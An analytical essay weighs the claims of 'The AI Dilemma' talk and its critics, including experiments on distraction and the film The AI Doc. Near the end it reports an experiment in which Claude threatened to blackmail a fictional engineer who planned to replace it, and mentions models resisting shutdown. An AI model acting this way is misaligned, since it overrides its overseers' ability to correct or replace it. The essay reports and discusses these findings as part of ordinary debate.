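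The elections of 2024 were calmer than many people had feared. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined political images, audio and video that people around the world had made with AI. Half were not meant to deceive, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. But this is weak evidence against Raskin's prediction that 2024 would be the last *human* election, because he was predicting what later elections would be like.

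Raskin also predicted that AI would become more persuasive than people. He imagined a program called AlphaPersuade, named after AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. Two copies of an AI would each get a secret topic and try to make the other say positive things about it. Raskin said that after enough rounds the AI would become "better than any known human at persuasion", and that this was already possible with the technology of 2023. He offered no evidence that an AI trained this way could persuade people, who may respond to different things than a copy of the AI does.

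A program that persuades better than any person would not by itself turn candidates into figureheads. Raskin conceded that the change had arguably begun in 2012 or 2016, when campaigns began testing different versions of their messages on voters. In that case AI speeds up an existing practice, a much smaller change than the end of human elections. The side with more computing power might gain an advantage, but its opponents can use the same technology, and Raskin gave no reason to think this advantage would outweigh everything else that decides an election. His claim about persuasion was unsupported when he made it, and the "last human election" was an overstatement.

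### Experts who expect too little

The talk's last major claim about AI's abilities was that even experts underestimate how fast they improve. Raskin's example was a 2021 contest in which professional forecasters competed for a $30,000 pot. On one question, they predicted that AI would reach 52% accuracy at competition mathematics in four years, but it passed 50% in less than one.

Raskin introduced the forecast as a mistake by "AI experts", and Harris said "these are the experts", but the forecasters were experts in forecasting. The forecast also covered only one question from a set, and a speaker can find a bad forecast in almost any set.

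Raskin's evidence was thin when he made the claim, but AI researchers' forecasts soon gave it some support. Between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, their estimate of when machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier. The new date could be wrong too, but such a large shift in little more than a year suggests that AI's progress had surprised them.

The claim also gives a reason to doubt the talk's extinction figure, which came from experts. If experts are bad at predicting what AI will do within four years, their estimates of whether it will eventually kill everyone deserve less trust, and those estimates could be too high or too low.

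## The charge that the talk spread panic and blurred different risks

Levy's *Wired* article on the New York showing was headlined "How to Start an AI Panic". He partly confirmed the extinction figure but thought the presentation was sensational. According to The Daily Beast, he compared it to *The Social Dilemma*, whose tone reminded him of *Reefer Madness*, a 1930s film notorious for exaggerating the dangers of cannabis.

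Weiss-Blatt compared the talk with *The Social Dilemma* in more detail. In Techdirt she accused Harris and Raskin of repeating a moral panic, meaning public alarm out of proportion to the threat. In the film, three men in a control room play the algorithm and control its users like puppets. She thought the talk attributed the same godlike power to AI and blamed it alone for harms that have many causes. She also contrasted Harris's 2022 remark on the television programme *60 Minutes* that inflammatory language gets people to share a post with his own promotion of the talk on Twitter, where he illustrated the extinction figure with a picture of a crashed aeroplane.

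The resemblance is mostly one of style. Whether the alarm is out of proportion depends on the size of the danger, which Weiss-Blatt treated as settled when she called extinction an imaginary threat. Her complaint about the talk's causal claims is stronger, because the talk cited no studies for the damage it blamed on social media.

The talk also discouraged disagreement in a way that she did not mention. Raskin began by warning the audience that their minds would stretch like a rubber band and then "snap back" once they got home. At the end he said it would feel as if "the rest of the world is gaslighting you", and that people at parties would ask to see the harm. He and Harris said they had the same experience, and they seem to have meant the warning kindly. But a listener who accepts it may attribute later doubts to a failure of imagination, though some of those doubts could be justified.

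### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The Daily Beast objected that the New York showing opened by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. It said the comparison was meant to frighten people and left no room for weighing risks against benefits, and pointed out that nuclear technology also produces carbon-free energy.

The San Francisco talk also repeatedly compares AI to nuclear weapons. In The Singju Post's transcript, Harris says he felt as if it were 1944 and Robert Oppenheimer had called from the Manhattan Project to ask for outside help. Raskin quotes Yuval Noah Harari's line that AI is to the "virtual and symbolic world" what nuclear weapons are to the physical one, and later adds that nuclear weapons don't make stronger nuclear weapons, but AI makes stronger AI.

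Harris also used the comparison to argue that people can avert disaster. In 1944, he said, anyone would have expected the bomb to end the world or spread to every country, yet only nine countries have it and governments signed test-ban treaties. He called the public release of AI "above ground testing". The phrase fits his request quite well, because the 1963 test-ban treaty let governments keep testing underground, much as he wanted companies to continue their research. He also said the comparison is imperfect, because few countries can afford to make a bomb, while AI is more like calculus, which is "available to everyone". Both speakers named benefits of AI, so The Daily Beast's complaint is unfair to the recorded version.

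Emily M. Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, discussed better objections in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast. They were responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's panel on AI's existential threat, not to the talk. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, argued that people who warn about superintelligence treat the machine as the one making decisions, and so excuse those who build it and profit from it. Nobody who debates nuclear weapons, she said, thinks the bombs make the decisions. Bender added that governments make promises about their own conduct in nuclear treaties, whereas an AI treaty would require them to promise to control private companies.

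Maréchal's objection applies to the talk's imagery of golems and aliens but not to its proposals, which put the burden of proof and legal liability on AI's makers. Bender's objection is harder to answer. Harris wanted a negotiated agreement "just like nuclear de-escalation", but he described a race between companies and didn't say who would enforce the agreement.

The Daily Beast also argued that too much caution can kill. It blamed campaigners against nuclear power for higher carbon emissions, the overpopulation scare for forced sterilisations in China, and opponents of genetically modified crops for blindness and death among children in poor countries. But it chose only warnings it considers mistaken. People who warned about asbestos and leaded petrol were right, and the harm came from ignoring them, so a list of past scares can't show whether the talk's warning is mistaken.

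Harris sounded much more certain in an interview with the broadcaster Glenn Beck in May 2023. He said he would have refused an AI that could cure his mother's cancer if developing it also released a "demon" that drove the world extinct a year later. When Swisher compared this to a dinner-party question, he answered, "But it's real." Weiss-Blatt later presented the remark as an argument against using AI for cancer treatment, but she misread it, since almost anyone would refuse a cure on those terms. The problem is that Harris's terms made extinction certain, whereas the talk had said that half the researchers surveyed put the chance at 10%.

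### From extinction to a Snapchat chatbot

Late in the talk, Harris told the audience that he and Raskin had not been talking about chatbots, bias and fairness, deepfakes, lost jobs or the "AGI apocalypse". He said their subject was the race to push AI into the world. This described the talk poorly, because Raskin had already played a recording in which a computer took over a speaker's voice after three seconds, and Harris had opened with the extinction figure, which he would repeat before the end.

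Most of the examples in between involved much more ordinary dangers. Raskin imagined a scammer who phones a child, records a few seconds of speech, then calls the parents in the child's voice to ask for a social security number. He said that he and Harris learned within a week of thinking of this that people were already running such scams.

In the Snapchat test, Raskin posed as a 13-year-old, and the chatbot said that a trip away with a much older man sounded like fun. When asked about having sex for the first time, it advised waiting until ready and practising safe sex, then suggested candles or music. In the exchange that Raskin read out, it did not warn the supposed child or suggest telling an adult.

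Examples like these directly support what Harris asked for. A company should find out how its chatbot will answer children before releasing it to them. The extinction figure supports the request much less. The survey question was about losing control of future advanced systems, and a laboratory could lose control of such a system before releasing it, so slowing the release of today's chatbots while research continues would leave that danger mostly unchanged.

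Releasing chatbots more slowly could reduce the risk of extinction. Chatbot sales help pay for the next model, so slower sales might slow research. People also come to depend on products, which makes later regulation harder, and this was the point of Harris's warning about entanglement. But he also reassured anyone worried about China by saying, "You can still do your research as fast as possible." If research does continue at full speed, slower release would offer much less protection.

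The pause letter, which Harris also signed, was a more natural response to the extinction figure because it targeted the training of stronger models. People who take existential risk seriously have otherwise said little against the talk. Katja Grace's caution about shortening her survey question to "extinction" comes closest, but she was not discussing how the talk combined the risks.

### The complaint from AI ethics

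Weiss-Blatt wrote that the talk's sensationalism "distracts us from the actual issues of today and tomorrow". She listed deepfakes, falsehoods, cybersecurity, bias and a lack of transparency among those issues. The talk covered some of these at length. Besides the cloned voices, Raskin described asking GPT to find a security flaw in an email server's code and write a program to exploit it. But the talk mentioned bias and transparency only in passing.

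Scholars of AI ethics have developed the argument further, though few have aimed it at the talk or at CHT by name. Hanna and Bender's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American, answers a 2023 statement on extinction risk from another organisation, the Center for AI Safety. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that helps employers underpay workers. In their view, AI companies benefit from warnings about extinction because regulators who are busy with imaginary scenarios pay less attention to what the companies' products already do.

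In their 2026 podcast, Hanna complained that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing before returning to extinction. She said one of his panellists, the AI researcher David Krueger, was "displacing accountability" by dwelling on how autonomous AI might become. She wanted to know who was choosing to connect it to critical systems.

Part of their case has aged badly. The essay compares language models to Magic 8 Balls, toys that answer questions at random. In the podcast, Hanna dismissed Krueger's statement that leading companies were using AI to write almost all their code, but AI now writes most of it. This weakens their claim that dangerous autonomous AI is a fantasy. It doesn't weaken their concern about the harms they list, since a false face-recognition match can put an innocent person in jail however capable the program is.

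Critics of *The Social Dilemma* had also complained about who got to speak in the film. According to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)*, Pranav Malhotra objected in Slate that it gave repentant technology workers an "easy ride to redemption" and ignored people who had organised communities for years. The same complaint applies to the talk. Harris said the talk's main request came from "all the top AI safety people that we know". When Raskin proposed a televised discussion, he named laboratory heads, safety experts "like the Eliezers" and unspecified "civic actors".

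The charge of criti-hype is about how such warnings affect public debate. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, argue that protesters who mix sound criticism with inflated claims of existential risk end up helping technology leaders, who use the same story of a threat to exaggerate what their products can do. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) credits the term to the historian Lee Vinsel and gives the European Union's AI Act as an example of the damage. Early drafts treated emotion-reading AI mainly as a tool of mass manipulation, until campaigners drew attention to the harms it was already causing. Rules aimed at an imagined use can miss existing ones, such as software that judges job applicants by their faces.

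### One race behind every harm

Harris and Raskin addressed the distraction argument in the talk itself. Raskin said that people who tried to fix addiction, disinformation and mental health separately would be "playing whack-a-mole", because the race for attention would keep producing new problems. Harris described AI similarly, saying that behind the visible worries about bias, lost jobs and transparency was a technology that would become entangled with society as it grew more powerful.

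In its podcast episode of 11 May 2023, the Center for Humane Technology moved closer to the ethicists. It rejected the idea that bad actors are the biggest threat and said the greatest risk comes from "normal, average uses of AI" that speed up processes already harming society and the planet. It blamed the "misaligned system of late stage capitalism". Hanna and Bender could agree with much of this. But it is a strange defence of a talk that opened with the risk of extinction and used many examples involving scammers, blackmailers and hostile governments.

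The race between companies explains the Snapchat case fairly well. Harris said Snapchat had added its chatbot because it feared losing to a rival that had one, and a company in that position has a reason to skip testing. The race explains much less about wrongful arrests, since a police force that trusts a bad face match isn't competing with anyone. A landlord's screening software could also discriminate just as much if only one company sold it.

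The speakers also did not show that treating harms one at a time fails. Harris himself used drugs and aeroplanes as precedents for AI, and regulators approve new drugs one by one without first ending competition between drug companies. Raskin's proposal to make companies pay for damage from leaked models would also deal with particular harms as they arise.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if no AI ever escapes control. For instance, a country full of false information might handle a nuclear crisis badly. If this is right, working on present harms is one way to reduce existential risk, and the talk was wrong to treat it as whack-a-mole. But the paper proposes mechanisms without estimating how large the effect would be.

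### Whether extinction warnings crowd out other worries

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the distraction argument on the public. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. All were in the United States except half of those in the second experiment. Some participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

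The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines compared with no headlines. The figure in brackets is the p-value, adjusted for the large number of tests. A low value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect this large.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
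| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The only sign of distraction is the 0.42-point fall in the second study. It narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the third study, which had 4,800 participants. In the first study, the extinction headlines even made people rate AI as more capable of causing immediate harm. Participants in the third study thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

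This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. An hour-long talk by persuasive speakers might have a different effect. The ratings in the table also can't measure competition for time or money, because a participant can rate both dangers highly without choosing between them, while a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise concludes that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

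The evidence on governments is weaker, but it doesn't show much crowding out either. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found little support for any of the four supposed effects behind the distraction argument: that extinction talk would increase hype and investment, help executives dominate policy debates, let companies steer discussion towards the future, and draw politicians into legislating for AI that doesn't exist yet. For example, ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

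Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so he is not a neutral judge. The examples also can't show what politicians would have done if nobody had warned them about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues accept that there may be some trade-offs. Removing biased material from training data, for instance, might do little to prevent a loss of control.

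As an example of misplaced attention, Bender said that one of the nine AI forums organised by Senator Chuck Schumer was entirely about existential risk. The example can also be read as evidence that existential risk did not get too much attention, since eight forums were left for other subjects.

### Chatbot deaths and *The AI Doc*

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) has since worked on present harms of the kind that Raskin's Snapchat test pointed to. In CHT's *The Race to Build God*, a conversation recorded at Davos in 2026, Harris said his team had worked on the cases of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after about six months of using ChatGPT, and Sewell Setzer, whose case involved a Character.AI chatbot. This work makes it hard to argue that CHT cares only about extinction. But Harris went beyond his evidence when he guessed that for every known death of this kind there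 are probably hundreds or thousands more.

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who appeared with him, gave a better reason than the race for discussing these deaths alongside the loss of control. He described both as misalignment, a mismatch between what people want and what an AI does, and said some of it is bound to occur because developers can't specify exactly what they want. One example is a chatbot that flatters users and can reinforce a depressed person's wish to self-harm. Another is a model that resists being shut down. Bengio traced that resistance to models learning by imitating people, who don't want to die. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude threatened to blackmail a fictional engineer who planned to replace it.

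Weiss-Blatt disputes what that experiment proves, writing in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* that the researchers pressed the model hard and went through hundreds of prompts to get the result. A contrived test can still show that a model is capable of blackmail, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would try it in ordinary use.

*The AI Doc*, the film she was reviewing, grew out of the talk and opened in cinemas on 27 March 2026. Its producers said that Harris came to them after ChatGPT appeared, and that they chose AI as their next subject after watching "The AI Dilemma". On a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, Raskin said he and Harris had wanted "a Day After for AI" ever since the talk, referring to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Harris had praised that film in San Francisco for helping Americans and Russians understand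 what they both stood to lose.

The film includes several of the ethicists who object to talk of extinction, among them Bender and Timnit Gebru. Reviewers quoted by Weiss-Blatt mostly complained that its co-director, Daniel Roher, didn't challenge the people he interviewed. One said the first half, with its extreme predictions of doom and plenty, played like "an overlong advertisement for the technology", which is the same criticism as the charge of criti-hype. Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future* was more favorable and called the film "surprisingly even-handed".

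Weiss-Blatt's main complaint about Harris is that the film places him midway between the pessimists and the enthusiasts, then closes with his call to action. She reports that CHT received $500,000 from the Future of Life Institute, partly for "messaging cohesion" among people working on existential risk. Harris readily acknowledges AI's benefits, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Movie Review*, and the grant doesn't make his arguments wrong. But an organisation that took money to coordinate one camp's message is not neutral, and Weiss-Blatt is right that viewers should know about the grant.
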